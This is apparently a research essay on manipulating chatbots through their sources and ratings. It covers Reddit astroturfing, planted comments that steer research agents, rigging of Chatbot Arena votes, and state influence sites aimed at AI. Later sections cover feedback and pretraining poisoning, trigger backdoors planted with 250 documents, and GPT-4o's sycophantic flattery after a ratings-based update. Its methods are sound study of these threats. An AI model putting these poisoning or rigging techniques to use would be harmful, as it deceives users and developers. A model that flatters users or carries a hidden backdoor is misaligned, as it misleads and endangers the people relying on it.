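Other defences also fail in some cases. A rule that measures trust from a starting point may give new fake accounts almost no weight, but it gives full weight to a brigade of long-standing members whom others trust. Software that looks for bursts of identical votes can detect a brigade, but it will also flag thousands of readers who mark down a newspaper after learning that it invented a story. Brigades and Sybils can also work together. In Douceur's voucher system, a large enough group of real members can admit any number of fake ones.

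### When is a campaign manipulation?

In a hypothetical case, a patients' charity finds a website selling a false cure for cancer. It emails its members to ask those who have read the site to rate it, and 81 give it a 0. In the same week, a political party asks its supporters to give a friendly news site a 1, and 81 do so, most without opening it. Everyone in both campaigns is a real person with one account. Many people would say that the charity's members were participating and the party's supporters were manipulating the ratings, but the operator's records show two sets of 81 matching votes.

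The best argument for counting organised votes is that the purpose of asking the public is to hear from it, and people with little time or influence usually get heard by organising. Nobody discards a vote in an election because a union drove the voter to the polling station. Ignoring campaigns would leave only the people who rate news sites for their own reasons, and Duncan's experiment suggests that they are a skewed sample too. An operator that can throw out votes as "coordinated" can also silence any movement it dislikes. Small minorities are especially at risk, because they can rarely affect a result unless they act together.

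The opposing argument starts from what the developer does with the number. A source rating used in training is a measurement, and averaging improves it only if the raters make different mistakes. People who follow one instruction make the same one. If the errors of *n* raters have an average correlation of *r* with one another, the raters carry as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)·r)

independent ones. At a correlation of only 0.1, 81 raters are worth nine. If all 81 simply repeat what an organiser told them, they are worth one. Pandey and colleagues apply similar reasoning to official records: when a country's sanctions list copies an entry from the United Nations, they do not count it as a second independent witness.

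The comparison with elections is also weaker than it looks, because both sides in an election know the date and can rally their supporters. Source ratings have no set date, so a brigade can target a site with 20 raters at a quiet time, and the people who would have voted the other way never find out.

However, the formula applies to spontaneous raters too. People who read the same newspapers and follow the same commentators make many of the same errors, and at a correlation of 0.1 the 200 honest raters would count as fewer than ten independent ones. The more people organise, the less independent their votes become, but the formula sets no threshold where participation becomes cheating. It is a reason to give matching votes less weight, whoever casts them, but not to treat the voters as frauds.

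An accusation of manipulation needs something more, such as payment, a false identity, or a rating the rater does not believe. By that standard, the charity's members did nothing wrong, and neither did party supporters who trusted the site, although their votes were poor evidence about it. Supporters who gave a 1 to a site they distrusted did cheat. An operator can sometimes trace payments or false identities but can hardly ever establish what a rater believed.

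Part of the dispute disappears if communities do not have to share one score. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (2016) proposes a protocol that helps users decide whom to deal with, and its guarantee holds for every group of honest users at once, even when their tastes are incompatible. A similar protocol might suit the community assistants that Tang proposes, since each could learn from the people its own users trust. A developer training a single model for everyone still has to give each website one weight and decide how much to let an organised group change that weight.

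## What have brigades, marketers and states been caught doing?

Most of the campaigns on record try to change what a chatbot finds in a web search rather than what it learned in training. A chatbot with web search fetches pages when a user asks a question and writes its answer from them, so a planted page can alter the answer without changing the model. The effect ends when the page disappears or the search stops finding it. Text or votes planted in training data would change the model, and the change could last as long as the model stays in use. There is good evidence that planted text can alter search-based answers, but none of the campaigns described below has been proven to change a trained model.

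### Promoting one's own product

Marketers have concentrated on Reddit because chatbots cite it often. In May 2026 it was the most-cited website across ChatGPT, Perplexity and two of Google's AI products, according to figures from the search-marketing company Semrush in The Verge's *Can Reddit fend off a new wave of AI SEO spam?* Much of the evidence about covert marketing comes from the volunteers who moderate Reddit's communities, called subreddits.

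In one skincare subreddit, a user asked about a spray for acne. Someone posting as Primary-Taro4254 replied that they had not tried that brand but liked a similar spray from Honeydew Labs, and added details such as the concentration of the active ingredient. The account had praised the Honeydew spray in several other threads, some about unrelated products. A moderator of r/SkincareAddiction, which has more than a million weekly visitors, took action against the account and set a filter to hold any post naming the brand for review. Nobody established who ran the account, and Honeydew Labs did not answer The Verge's questions. Moderators usually have to judge from a pattern of posts, which can be strong evidence that an account is advertising but doesn't prove who paid for it.

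In late May 2026, the moderators of r/biohackers, a subreddit about supplements and experimental drugs, banned new stand-alone posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy and moved both subjects into weekly threads. They blamed vendors who were using the subreddit to get their products into chatbots' answers (Koebler, 2026, *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*). The ban also restricted honest users who wanted to start a discussion of those treatments.

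A moderator later gave an example of such a post, according to 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*. Someone started a thread about high cholesterol and included screenshots from an app that tracks peptide doses. After a series of comments, the poster edited the post to add a link to the app, "since people keep asking". The moderator believes that the app's makers wrote the post and used bots for some of the comments.

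Companies openly sell brand mentions on Reddit. EMARKETER's *Are marketers seeking AI citations ruining Reddit?* reports that one agency charges from $2,500 a month for 35 to 100 mentions, or as little as $25 each. The price shows that customers will pay for mentions, but not that the mentions work.

In July 2026 Reddit reported that its systems were catching about 25,000 spam posts and comments a day and had removed almost two million inauthentic votes a day over three months, according to Social Media Today's *Reddit reports more than 23M daily spam views*. Social Media Today took the numbers as a sign that manipulation had grown. Reddit attributed the rise in detected spam mainly to better tools, according to The Star's *Reddit is cracking down on AI marketing slop with its own AI* (2026). Outsiders cannot check either explanation, because Reddit counts only what it catches and nobody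 knows how much it misses. The figures also do not separate votes meant to influence chatbots from those meant to sell something to Reddit's own readers.

Some moderators have tried disclosure instead of bans. The moderators of r/indieheads, a music subreddit, found four accounts in a week that they believed belonged to record labels, because each had posted only about one label's artists. They set up a scheme that lets labels take part openly under a verified name. Dozens have joined, but a label that wants its praise to look like a fan's has no reason to sign up.

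### How little text it takes to change an answer

Three researchers at Cornell University, Triedman, Zhang and Shmatikov, measured how planted comments affect research agents, which are programs that search the web and write answers with citations. The agents cited user-written sites such as Reddit and Wikipedia in about half of all queries. In one test, the researchers added one sentence recommending the restaurant Sol Azteca to a comment from an Austin food subreddit. When asked for the best Mexican restaurants near Austin, an agent recommended Sol Azteca and linked to the Reddit thread. In another test, an agent recommended a dating app that did not exist.

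A passage of about 13 words was often enough, especially if it closely resembled the user's question. Triedman told 404 Media that many of these systems use similarity to the question as a substitute for accuracy. Zhang said they treat a random Reddit comment and a government website almost alike.

The team thought it unethical to pollute the live web, so it copied real Reddit threads and inserted the extra text when the agent fetched them, without posting anything on Reddit. The experiment is therefore good evidence of what an agent does with a planted sentence after retrieving it. It does not measure how often a real attacker could get that far, since a moderator might delete the comment or the search might miss the thread.

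The result also shows that an attacker may not need votes. A comment on a popular thread can benefit from Reddit's general reputation even if nobody has voted for it. According to Triedman, the systems rely on the moderators of the sites they read to decide what can be trusted. Fake votes may still help by keeping a thread visible, but removing them would not remove the planted sentence.

A tactic that works this month may also fail the next. Reddit's share of ChatGPT's citations fell in August 2026, according to figures from the monitoring company Promptwatch in Axios' *Reddit fades from ChatGPT citations* (2026). A developer can reduce a site's influence on search-based answers by changing how the search works. Removing a planted claim from a model that had already learned it would be harder.

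The same marketing comments could also reach AI training data, because Reddit licenses its content to Google for training Gemini models. EMARKETER reports that Reddit is considering ending that agreement. Nobody has traced a particular marketing campaign from Reddit into a model.

### Burying a rival

Promoting a product leaves traces because somebody has to name it repeatedly. Downvoting a rival can be harder to detect, since a downvote needs no text and most sites do not show who cast it.

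The clearest case comes from Digg, a news-sharing site where users could vote stories up or "bury" them. In 2010 the left-leaning magazine AlterNet published an investigation of the Digg Patriots, a group of nearly a hundred conservatives who used a mailing list to direct one another to stories they wanted buried. They also targeted particular users and websites. AlterNet could document the brigade only because an investigator had obtained the group's messages. Because AlterNet opposed the group politically, its estimate of how many stories the group suppressed deserves more caution than the messages.

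States have more often attacked a rival's reputation than its vote count. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts that the company banned and that probably originated in China. One wrote comments and made images blaming data centres for rising electricity prices. The other criticised American technology policy and tariffs in posts that appeared on X through a network of apparently fake accounts. Some of those accounts also claimed that ChatGPT had leaked their personal data, which OpenAI says is false.

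OpenAI compared this to an earlier campaign against companies that mine or process rare earths, which are metals used in electronics. In 2022 a pro-China network used fake accounts to attack Lynas, an Australian company planning a processing plant in Texas. The network later targeted two other companies after they announced new production in North America.

Most of the posts that OpenAI identified got little or no engagement. OpenAI placed the activity in Category One, the lowest of six levels on a scale of influence campaigns' reach, meaning that it stayed on one platform and did not spread beyond its own accounts. The operators were trying to persuade people, and OpenAI gave no evidence that they wanted to change a model's training data. OpenAI has a stake in the subject, because it was one of the targets and depends on the data centres that the posts criticised, but it acknowledged that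 the operators were exploiting concerns that many Americans sincerely hold.

### Rigging a chatbot leaderboard

Votes on chatbots are a more direct target. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, users compare two answers to the same prompt and vote for the better one. They see the models' names only after voting. The site combines millions of votes into a ranking that companies cite in their advertising. Its operators have also published many of the votes and conversations, which developers can use for preference tuning.

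Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, found that roughly a thousand votes could move a model up or down the ranking if the site had no defences against bots. The site hides which model wrote each answer, so the researchers trained a simple program to identify the model from its habits of wording, and it was right more than 95 per cent of the time. An attacker could then vote for the target model whenever it appeared, or against it to help a rival.

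The anonymity still slows vote rigging, because a chosen model rarely appears. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025), Min, Pang and colleagues noted that the site had more than 190 models and that each appeared in only about one per cent of new contests. At that rate, casting a thousand votes on one model would take about 100,000 contests.

Min and colleagues found a cheaper method. The site gives each model a rating R, chosen so that the probability of model A beating model B is close to

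P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64 per cent of their contests. The site fits all the ratings together, so an attacker can affect one model's position by voting in contests between other models. For example, an attacker can raise a model from tenth place to ninth by voting against the ninth-placed model in its contests with others. Using about 1.7 million past votes, Min and colleagues calculated that a few hundred rigged votes could improve a model's rank if the attacker made use of every contest.

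Both teams used simulations or past data and did not alter the live ranking. Huang and colleagues worked with the site's developers on countermeasures. The site already limited how fast a visitor could vote, screened out bots and looked for malicious users. The developers were adding a test to tell humans from programs and a requirement to log in. These measures make each fake vote more expensive, but they would be less effective against a company that asked a few hundred of its employees to vote.

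A company can also improve its ranking without fake votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that Meta privately tested 27 versions of its models on the site before releasing Llama 4. If a company tests many versions and publishes only the best score, that score will be partly luck. The site's operators disputed parts of the analysis and defended private testing as a service to developers. The votes were honest, so software that looks for suspicious voters would have found nothing wrong.

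### Ageing accounts before using them

Many sites give new accounts less influence or watch them more closely, because a new account may be fake. When OpenAI closely examined some of the fake accounts that claimed ChatGPT had leaked their data, it found that all of them had been created in late 2025 and had few posts and few or no followers. It also found that X appeared to have suspended them all. An operator who can wait has a reason to build up an ordinary history for each account before using it.

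The other group in OpenAI's investigation planned to do this. Its members asked ChatGPT to polish internal work reports on how they meant to operate. One report, about Facebook, recommended creating believable people with daily lives, starting with posts about lifestyle and current affairs, and having the accounts interact so that their support for one another looked natural. The group also planned to keep backup accounts and to separate the accounts' activity so that Facebook would not notice the coordination. These reports are unusually direct records of intent, since the operators were describing their own work to their employer or client, but they do not show that the method succeeded.

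Marketers use the same tactic. Moderators of r/biohackers described "warmed up" accounts, which build up a posting history before they mention a product, according to TechSpot's *Spammers are flooding Reddit with fake posts*. They also described vendors paying real people to post from their own accounts, which already have a genuine history. 404 Media's *AI Is Poisoning Reddit to Promote Products and Game Google* documented that by 2024 marketers were already using bot-run accounts and buying existing ones to promote products on Reddit.

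Wikipedia editors with a good record can be elected as administrators, who can block other editors and protect pages from changes. In 2008 the website Electronic Intifada published emails from a group organised by CAMERA, an American organisation that campaigns against what it sees as anti-Israel bias in the media. The emails advised volunteers to work on uncontroversial articles first and encouraged some to seek election as administrators. CAMERA said it was teaching people to correct errors within Wikipedia's rules, but Wikipedia's administrators disagreed and sanctioned several of the editors. The volunteers were real people whose early edits may well have been useful, so a system that scored them on past work would have rated them highly until they began to use their standing.

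### Choosing targets that few people watch

A few accounts can decide a post's score if they vote first. In 2014 Reddit banned one of its most popular users, a biologist known as Unidan, for voting with five extra accounts. He admitted using them to give his new posts an early lift and to vote down people he was arguing with. Reddit's ranking gives early votes a large influence on whether other people see a post, so five votes could matter on a new post even though they would have made no difference to one with thousands.

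An experiment supports the idea that early votes attract more. In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) randomly gave some new comments on a news-sharing site a single upvote. Those comments ended with ratings 25 per cent higher on average than comments left alone. A single downvote had no lasting effect, because other users tended to correct it. The study covered comments rather than news sources, but it suggests that a few fake upvotes may distort ratings more than a few fake downvotes.

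Old discussions are another target, because few readers are left to object but search engines can still find the threads. The rules of r/FoodNYC, a subreddit about New York restaurants, specifically mention brands that comment on old posts, according to The Verge.

For a chatbot that searches the web, a question that few pages answer is like an item with few raters. Researchers call this a *data void*. BGR's *You Can Easily Trick AI Chatbots Like ChatGPT And Gemini* recounts how Thomas Germain, a BBC reporter, used a blog to get chatbots to name him the champion hot-dog eater among technology journalists. No honest page ranked journalists by their hot-dog eating, so his had no competition. The radio programme Marketplace reported a similar test, in which a researcher invented a deodorant brand and got ChatGPT to recommend it over real products. The second result is more worrying, because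 there are plenty of pages about deodorant. Both tests involved live search and do not show that any model learned the false claim.

### Planting material where trusted communities will cite it

In the tactics described so far, attackers try to raise or lower a target's own standing. They can also place material on a site that people already trust. If a developer weights training data by source ratings, a planted page benefits from the site's rating without any votes of its own.

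In 2015, Wikipedia's volunteer editors uncovered a commercial Sybil attack on its contents and blocked 381 accounts. The case is known as Orangemoody, after the first account they identified. The people behind the accounts offered to sell small businesses and artists articles about themselves, sometimes after other editors had rejected a draft, and then asked for more money to protect the articles. The editors deleted 210 articles.

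Groups with political aims have also recruited real editors. In 2024 the online magazine Pirate Wires reported that volunteers connected with Tech for Palestine, a pro-Palestinian group, were coordinating Wikipedia edits through a private chat server. As with CAMERA's volunteers, the dispute was partly about whether they were improving articles or avoiding the requirement to settle disagreements in public. Private coordination is a problem for Wikipedia because editors who look independent on a discussion page may have agreed on their positions elsewhere.

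Such coordination could also affect Wikipedia's verdicts on which sources are reliable. Each side in the Israel-Palestine conflict has accused the other of packing the discussions that lead to these verdicts, but there is much less documentary evidence of fake accounts deciding a verdict than of fake accounts writing articles. A few respected editors acting together would be a more serious threat than a crowd of new accounts repeating one argument, which might achieve little.

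OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an attempt to build a new source that people would trust. OpenAI had banned ChatGPT accounts in Russia that were promoting the International Burke Institute, which called itself an expert community based in Israel. The institute's website claimed famous scholars such as Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts. OpenAI checked 36 of the articles that the site linked to its experts and found that 34 had been copied from elsewhere, sometimes under the wrong name. For example, the site attributed a paper on migration to an Australian professor of food science. Alongside the copied articles, it published its own "sovereignty index", which favoured Russia.

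The operators then tried to post fabricated papers by fictitious authors on real research-sharing platforms. Meta, which investigated related accounts on Facebook and Instagram, found these attempts, according to Brandt in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*. A reader or program that trusted those platforms might have trusted the papers too.

Most of the campaign's social media posts got few views, although its Telegram channels generally had between 10,000 and 20,000 followers each. OpenAI put the campaign at the lower end of Category Three, which covers campaigns on several platforms with some signs of reaching real audiences. The institute has disputed press coverage of the findings, but Brandt notes that it did not address UNICEF's denial that the two were partners. OpenAI does not claim that the operators were trying to influence chatbots' answers. The campaign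 is evidence that a state-linked group will work to make a source look authoritative, and the same website could be used to influence either people or chatbots.

Two campaigns on behalf of Israel targeted AI more directly. In the first, the search-modelling company Market Brew created nine websites with content designed for chatbots to pick up, according to Axios' *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign* (2026). The company's investors include the firm of Brad Parscale, a former Trump campaign manager who helped Israel mount the influence campaign. The strategists built an imitation AI platform and checked whether it drew on the sites. That test could help them improve their pages, but even if the imitation used the sites, that would be weak evidence that ChatGPT or Gemini did.

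The second was the Hanover Institute for Public Policy, a website that resembles an American think tank. It published about a hundred unsigned reports in nine days, 73 of them in two days, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* An advertising firm created the site and received nearly a million dollars through subcontracts from the Israeli government. Many of the reports' titles are questions a person might type into a chatbot, such as whether a pro-Israel lobbying group uses "dark money" in elections. Responsible Statecraft's *Israel creates fake think tank in likely attempt to dupe AI chatbots* (2026) took these titles and the speed of publication as signs that the reports were written for machines.

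The Hanover Institute's site has a small disclaimer at the bottom of the page, and the US Justice Department's register of foreign agents holds a copy of its *Do Large Language Models Have Racial Bias?* (2026), received on 7 August. A lawyer could find out who was behind the article, but a chatbot summarising it might well leave that out. Columbia Journalism Review's columnist argues that such material ends up in a model's training data, where its origin is lost. This is possible because developers collect much of the public web, but they also filter it. She gives no example of a model learning from the site.

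### Does the Pravda network groom chatbots or fill gaps?

The longest-running dispute about such seeding concerns the Pravda network, around 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. In early 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a Washington research group, estimated that the network was publishing at least 3.6 million articles a year. Few people visit the sites, which are awkward to navigate and badly translated. The research group concluded that the articles were probably meant for machines, and called the tactic "LLM grooming", meaning publishing text in bulk in the hope that large language models will absorb it.

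NewsGuard tested the idea in March 2025. Its staff asked ten chatbots about 15 false claims that the network had spread. They presented each claim in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from someone trying to spread it. The chatbots repeated the false claim in 33 per cent of the 450 answers. In 56 answers, or about 12 per cent, they linked to one of the network's articles.

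Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* They asked four chatbots about claims associated with the network. Only 5 per cent of the answers repeated disinformation, and 8 per cent referred to a Pravda site, often while warning that the claim was unverified or disputed. These references tended to appear when reliable outlets had hardly covered the story. The researchers therefore blamed data voids, concluding that the chatbots cited Pravda because their searches found little else.

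The two sets of results are closer than their headlines suggest. Links to the network were fairly uncommon in both, at 12 and 8 per cent. The results differ much more in how often the chatbots repeated false claims, but the choice of questions could explain much of that gap, since two-thirds of NewsGuard's prompts either assumed the claim was true or asked for help spreading it. This is a fair test of how a chatbot handles a hostile user, but it doesn't measure how often an ordinary user would encounter Russian propaganda. NewsGuard also sells AI developers data meant to prevent such errors.

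The explanations are also compatible. A propagandist who wants to influence chatbots would benefit from writing about subjects that nobody else covers, and a network that publishes millions of articles will fill many data voids whether or not it tries to. John Mark Dougan, an American in Moscow who runs other pro-Russian websites, said publicly in January 2025 that pushing Russian narratives could change AI worldwide. His statement is some evidence of intent, but it doesn't show what the Pravda network's operators intend, and whether the tactic works doesn't depend on their intentions.

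The two explanations call for different remedies. If the network's influence comes from the volume of its articles, developers should block its sites and look for others like it. If it comes from a lack of alternatives, another propagandist could fill the gap after the sites were blocked, and a chatbot would do better to say that it had found no reliable source.

Neither figure shows that the network has changed a trained model. A link to a Pravda article suggests that the chatbot found it by searching the web. An answer that repeats a claim without a link might draw on training, but it might also come from another website that carried the same story. Researchers could tell these apart by asking the same model the same questions with web search off, and by comparing versions trained before and after the network began publishing a claim.

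Wikipedia pages also link to the network's sites. In 2025 the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab and the Finnish company CheckFirst counted almost 2,000 of these links, across 44 languages. The links alone don't identify who added them, since an honest editor could have mistaken a Pravda site for a local news outlet. But even a link added by mistake gives the network a citation from a community that readers and AI developers trust, which it would otherwise need fake accounts to get.

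## How far does a manipulated signal move the trained model?

Nobody has traced any of these campaigns into a trained model, so the evidence on what manipulation can achieve comes from researchers who trained models on data they controlled. A fake rating affects a model only if it changes a reward or the weight of some text, the model learns something different as a result, and that difference survives later training. For votes on a model's answers, one team has traced the effect through to the model's behaviour, but it did not test whether the change survived further training. No published experiment appears to have done the same for source ratings, so their effect has to be inferred by combining separate measurements.

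### Hostile votes on answers

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether someone with no special access could teach a model a falsehood. Their simulated attacker could ask questions and vote on the answers, like any user, but could not write the answers or edit the training data. They worked mainly with Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned), and tuned it on 2,000 rated answers. The attacker had rated 200 of these, voting for false statements about invented animals, and the rest came from an ordinary set of ratings.

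The researchers then asked the model to choose between a true and a false statement about one of these animals. Before the attack, it chose the false statement 5 per cent of the time. Afterwards, it did so 51 per cent of the time, or 65 per cent if the attacker's conversations had included the question used in the test. When the researchers simulated an attacker who could write directly into the training data, the model chose the false statement in 97 per cent of multiple-choice trials and repeated the falsehood in 93 per cent of open-ended answers.

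A model that guessed between two options would be wrong half the time. At 51 per cent, the votes had removed the model's tendency to pick the true answer without making it tend towards the false one.

Chatbot users rarely offer a choice of two answers, and the attack was much less effective on open questions. With up to 5,000 training examples, 10 to 40 per cent of them hostile, the model reverted to what it had learned earlier. It repeated the falsehoods only in a preliminary test with 10,000 examples, half of them hostile, and then in 16 per cent of its answers. An attacker is unlikely to supply half of all the feedback on a popular chatbot.

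Votes had a larger effect on how the model wrote computer code. With 200 hostile examples out of 2,000, it used an insecure setting in 60 per cent of open-ended programming tasks. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it can already do than to teach it a new fact that conflicts with what it has already learned. They did not test whether votes could make a model favour one familiar newspaper over another, but that may be more like the coding task than the invented animals, in which case votes could shift it fairly easily.

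The researchers also used votes to plant false financial news, such as a sudden fall in the stock market. The model chose the false headline 34 per cent of the time before the attack and about 81 per cent afterwards. The number of hostile votes mattered more than their share. A hundred hostile examples still produced a rate of 73 per cent when mixed with 10,000 ordinary ones. According to the researchers, this is because the hostile votes all push in the same direction, while ordinary votes concern other subjects and do little to cancel them.

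If that holds at larger scales, a large volume of honest feedback would not protect a popular chatbot. But Meta's heart experiment used a million examples, so a hundred hostile ones would be one in 10,000, and nobody has tested a proportion that low. Meta also passed the reactions through a reward model, whereas Zephyr learned directly from the votes. If a developer limited how many votes each account could contribute, an attacker would need more accounts.

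The training method also matters. The main results come from KTO, which learns from separate upvotes and downvotes. With DPO, a common alternative that learns from pairs of answers, Hillel and colleagues reported effects of 11 per cent on multiple-choice questions, relative to the original model, and 5 per cent on open questions. They call these effects comparable to the KTO results, but the attack appears much weaker on these figures.

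A developer might not notice a successful attack. The model's score on a short test of general knowledge barely changed, even when the attacker had direct access to the data. The researchers also got GPT-5, a much stronger commercial model, to produce the false statements in 43 per cent of trials, and an attacker could upvote those responses. They did not train GPT-5 on such votes, so they have not shown that it would learn from them.

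When a company retrains its model regularly, an attacker can see what worked and adjust. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (*Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, 2025) proved limits on the damage such an attacker can do, but worked them out only for estimating averages and for simple classifiers, not for language models.

### When honest ratings changed ChatGPT

User ratings have changed a major commercial model without any attacker. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

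According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward in training. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so rewarding their approval probably made the problem worse.

Meta's experiment shows how adding a reward can reduce the influence of the existing ones. Without the heart score, the scores for helpfulness and safety made up all of the reward. With the heart score at its highest weight of 0.3, their share fell to 1/1.3, or about 77 per cent, even though their own weights had not changed. OpenAI has not published the weights it used.

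OpenAI's account is good evidence that ratings contributed, since the company was admitting a mistake, but it does not isolate their effect. The same update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and added fresher data, and OpenAI said its assessment was early. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

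OpenAI's tests failed to catch the model's sycophancy before the full release. The company had tried the model on a small group of users, who liked it, and looked at measures that included their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead. A developer that uses user ratings both to train a model and to test it may miss whatever is wrong with the ratings. Hostile accounts could exploit this by voting in both the training data and the test.

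### Getting text into the training data

A source rating affects a model through web text, so its influence depends on which pages reach the training data and what the model learns from them. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) measured both for comments that an attacker might post under other people's web pages.

They estimated the chance that a planted comment would end up in the training data by multiplying three proportions:

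0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13 per cent

The first number is the share of web pages with comments, from a sample of 181,857 pages in Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use. The second is the share of planted comments that remained after software converted each page to plain text. The last is the share of those that then passed a developer's filters. About 29 per cent of pages passed simple checks on features such as length and repetition, 40 per cent of those passed the language checks, and 47 per cent of the pages still left passed a quality test.

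At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 186,000 pages to plant 250 documents in the data, which is a lot of work for a person but may not be for a program.

The estimate could be wrong in either direction. Graf and colleagues replaced comments in saved copies of pages rather than posting on live websites. They may have overestimated the attacker's chances, because real sites have moderators and spam filters. But the 0.034 counts every page without comments as a failed attempt. An attacker could skip those pages, and about 4 per cent of the comments on the rest would survive. The filters came from Dolma 3, an openly documented set of training data, and another company's filters might remove more or fewer comments.

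The filters kept or dropped whole pages, so a planted comment stayed in the data if the article above it did. A source rating would have the same weakness, because a comment under a trusted newspaper's article would share the newspaper's rating. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments before training or filtering them separately. An attacker could not plant text through automated advertisements, because their text loads only after a crawler like Common Crawl's has saved the page.

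### What planted text does to a model

To measure the effect on behaviour, Graf and colleagues trained models of five sizes from scratch and mixed in short texts that favoured one company over a rival: Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. The texts made up 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1 per cent of the training tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads.

The team then tested how often each model gave a higher probability to a sentence favouring, say, Citroën than to the same sentence with the two names swapped. None of the test sentences were in the training data. A model with no preference would score 50 per cent, and the models trained without planted text scored between 51 and 57.

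The researchers tested each model before instruction tuning, when it is called a base model, and again afterward. Instruction tuning uses example conversations to teach a model how to respond to requests. The tuning data contained no planted text. The table shows how many percentage points the planted text added to the score.

| Parameters | Base, 0.001% | Base, 0.01% | Base, 0.1% | Tuned, 0.001% | Tuned, 0.01% | Tuned, 0.1% |
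|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +9.5 | +18.6 | +1.8 | +5.5 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +4.7 | +16.0 | +20.1 | +3.1 | +5.3 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +15.1 | +19.6 | +4.2 | +2.9 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +17.6 | +20.7 | +1.5 | +2.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +18.7 | +19.0 | +2.3 | +3.3 | +2.6 |

Base models of different sizes look much more alike when compared at similar amounts of planted text than at the same percentage dose. About 260,000 tokens moved the 65-million-parameter model by 9.5 points, and about 280,000 moved the 709-million-parameter model by 11.1. The larger models seem easier to influence at the lowest dose, 0.001 per cent, but that dose came to roughly 520,000 tokens for the largest model and 26,000 for the smallest, because each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter. Above about 2.5 million tokens, extra text made little difference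 to a base model of any size.

Instruction tuning removed much of the effect, especially in the larger models. At the highest dose, the smallest model kept about 40 per cent of its shift and the largest about 14 per cent. Graf and colleagues did not test why, but larger models tend to learn more from each example, so the same clean conversations may have changed them more.

Another possible reason is the test format. The researchers tested the base models with text laid out like the planted comments, but tested the tuned models in a chat format. A larger model may tie what it learns more closely to the format it learned it in, so less of the bias would appear in a chat. Some of the results fit this explanation. In the tuned 1.3-billion-parameter model, planted text laid out as a conversation still had an effect of 2.6 points, while text without conversation labels had none (−0.3). But in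 the smallest model, the unlabelled text had the largest effect after tuning, at 9.0 points.

The differences among the larger tuned models are too small to support firm conclusions. Each pair of companies had only 20 test items, and the 709-million-parameter model kept less of the bias than the larger one. The effect also may not keep shrinking in commercial chatbots, which are far larger than any of these models and go through more kinds of post-training.

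### Why 250 documents can plant a trigger

A better-known result makes data poisoning look much easier. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They planted documents in the training data in which gibberish followed an unusual string of characters. Planting 250 was enough to make models of every size produce gibberish whenever the string appeared and behave normally otherwise, but planting 100 was not.

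The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training data. That model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text did not protect it. The amount of planted text also mattered more than its share in Graf's base models.

Souly and colleagues planted a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Ordinary text hardly ever contains the trigger, so almost nothing else in the training data trains the model to respond to it differently. Planted claims about Renault or a newspaper have to compete with all the other training text on the subject, and they have to affect answers to ordinary questions. A backdoor is therefore easier to plant, and the result does not mean that 250 articles can make a model treat a news site as trustworthy. A backdoor is also much less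 useful to a propagandist who wants to reach the general public, because it works only for someone who uses the trigger.

A backdoor can also fade. In a separate experiment, Souly and colleagues taught a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger. The attack slowly became less reliable as they continued training the model on clean text.

How planted text is written may affect how long its effect lasts. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tests attacks on AI programs that carry out tasks. It compares documents that demonstrate the harmful response with documents that state the connection between trigger and response as if it were a fact. The second kind had the stronger effect after clean post-training, possibly because post-training replaces a model's habits of response without correcting its false beliefs. If so, a false claim about a news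 source might also last longer than Graf's results suggest. But these attacks used triggers, while Graf's texts had to change answers to ordinary questions.

Anthropic, an AI company that took part in the 250-document study, warns that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more complicated behaviour. It also argues that getting text into the training data was already harder for attackers than writing enough of it. A manipulated source rating could help attackers get text in by moving a site past a filter that would otherwise have excluded it.

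### From a higher rating to a changed answer

The effect of a manipulated source rating can be estimated by combining these measurements with the weighting rule. If a source supplies a share *p* of the training tokens and its weight is multiplied by *k*, its new share is

kp / (1 − p + kp)

If a source supplies 0.01 per cent of the tokens, a tenfold increase in its weight raises its share to almost exactly 0.1 per cent. If its text were as persuasive as Graf's planted comments, the bias in the 65-million-parameter base model would rise from 9.5 to 18.6 points. The model would favour the source's preferred company in about 74 per cent of comparisons instead of 65.

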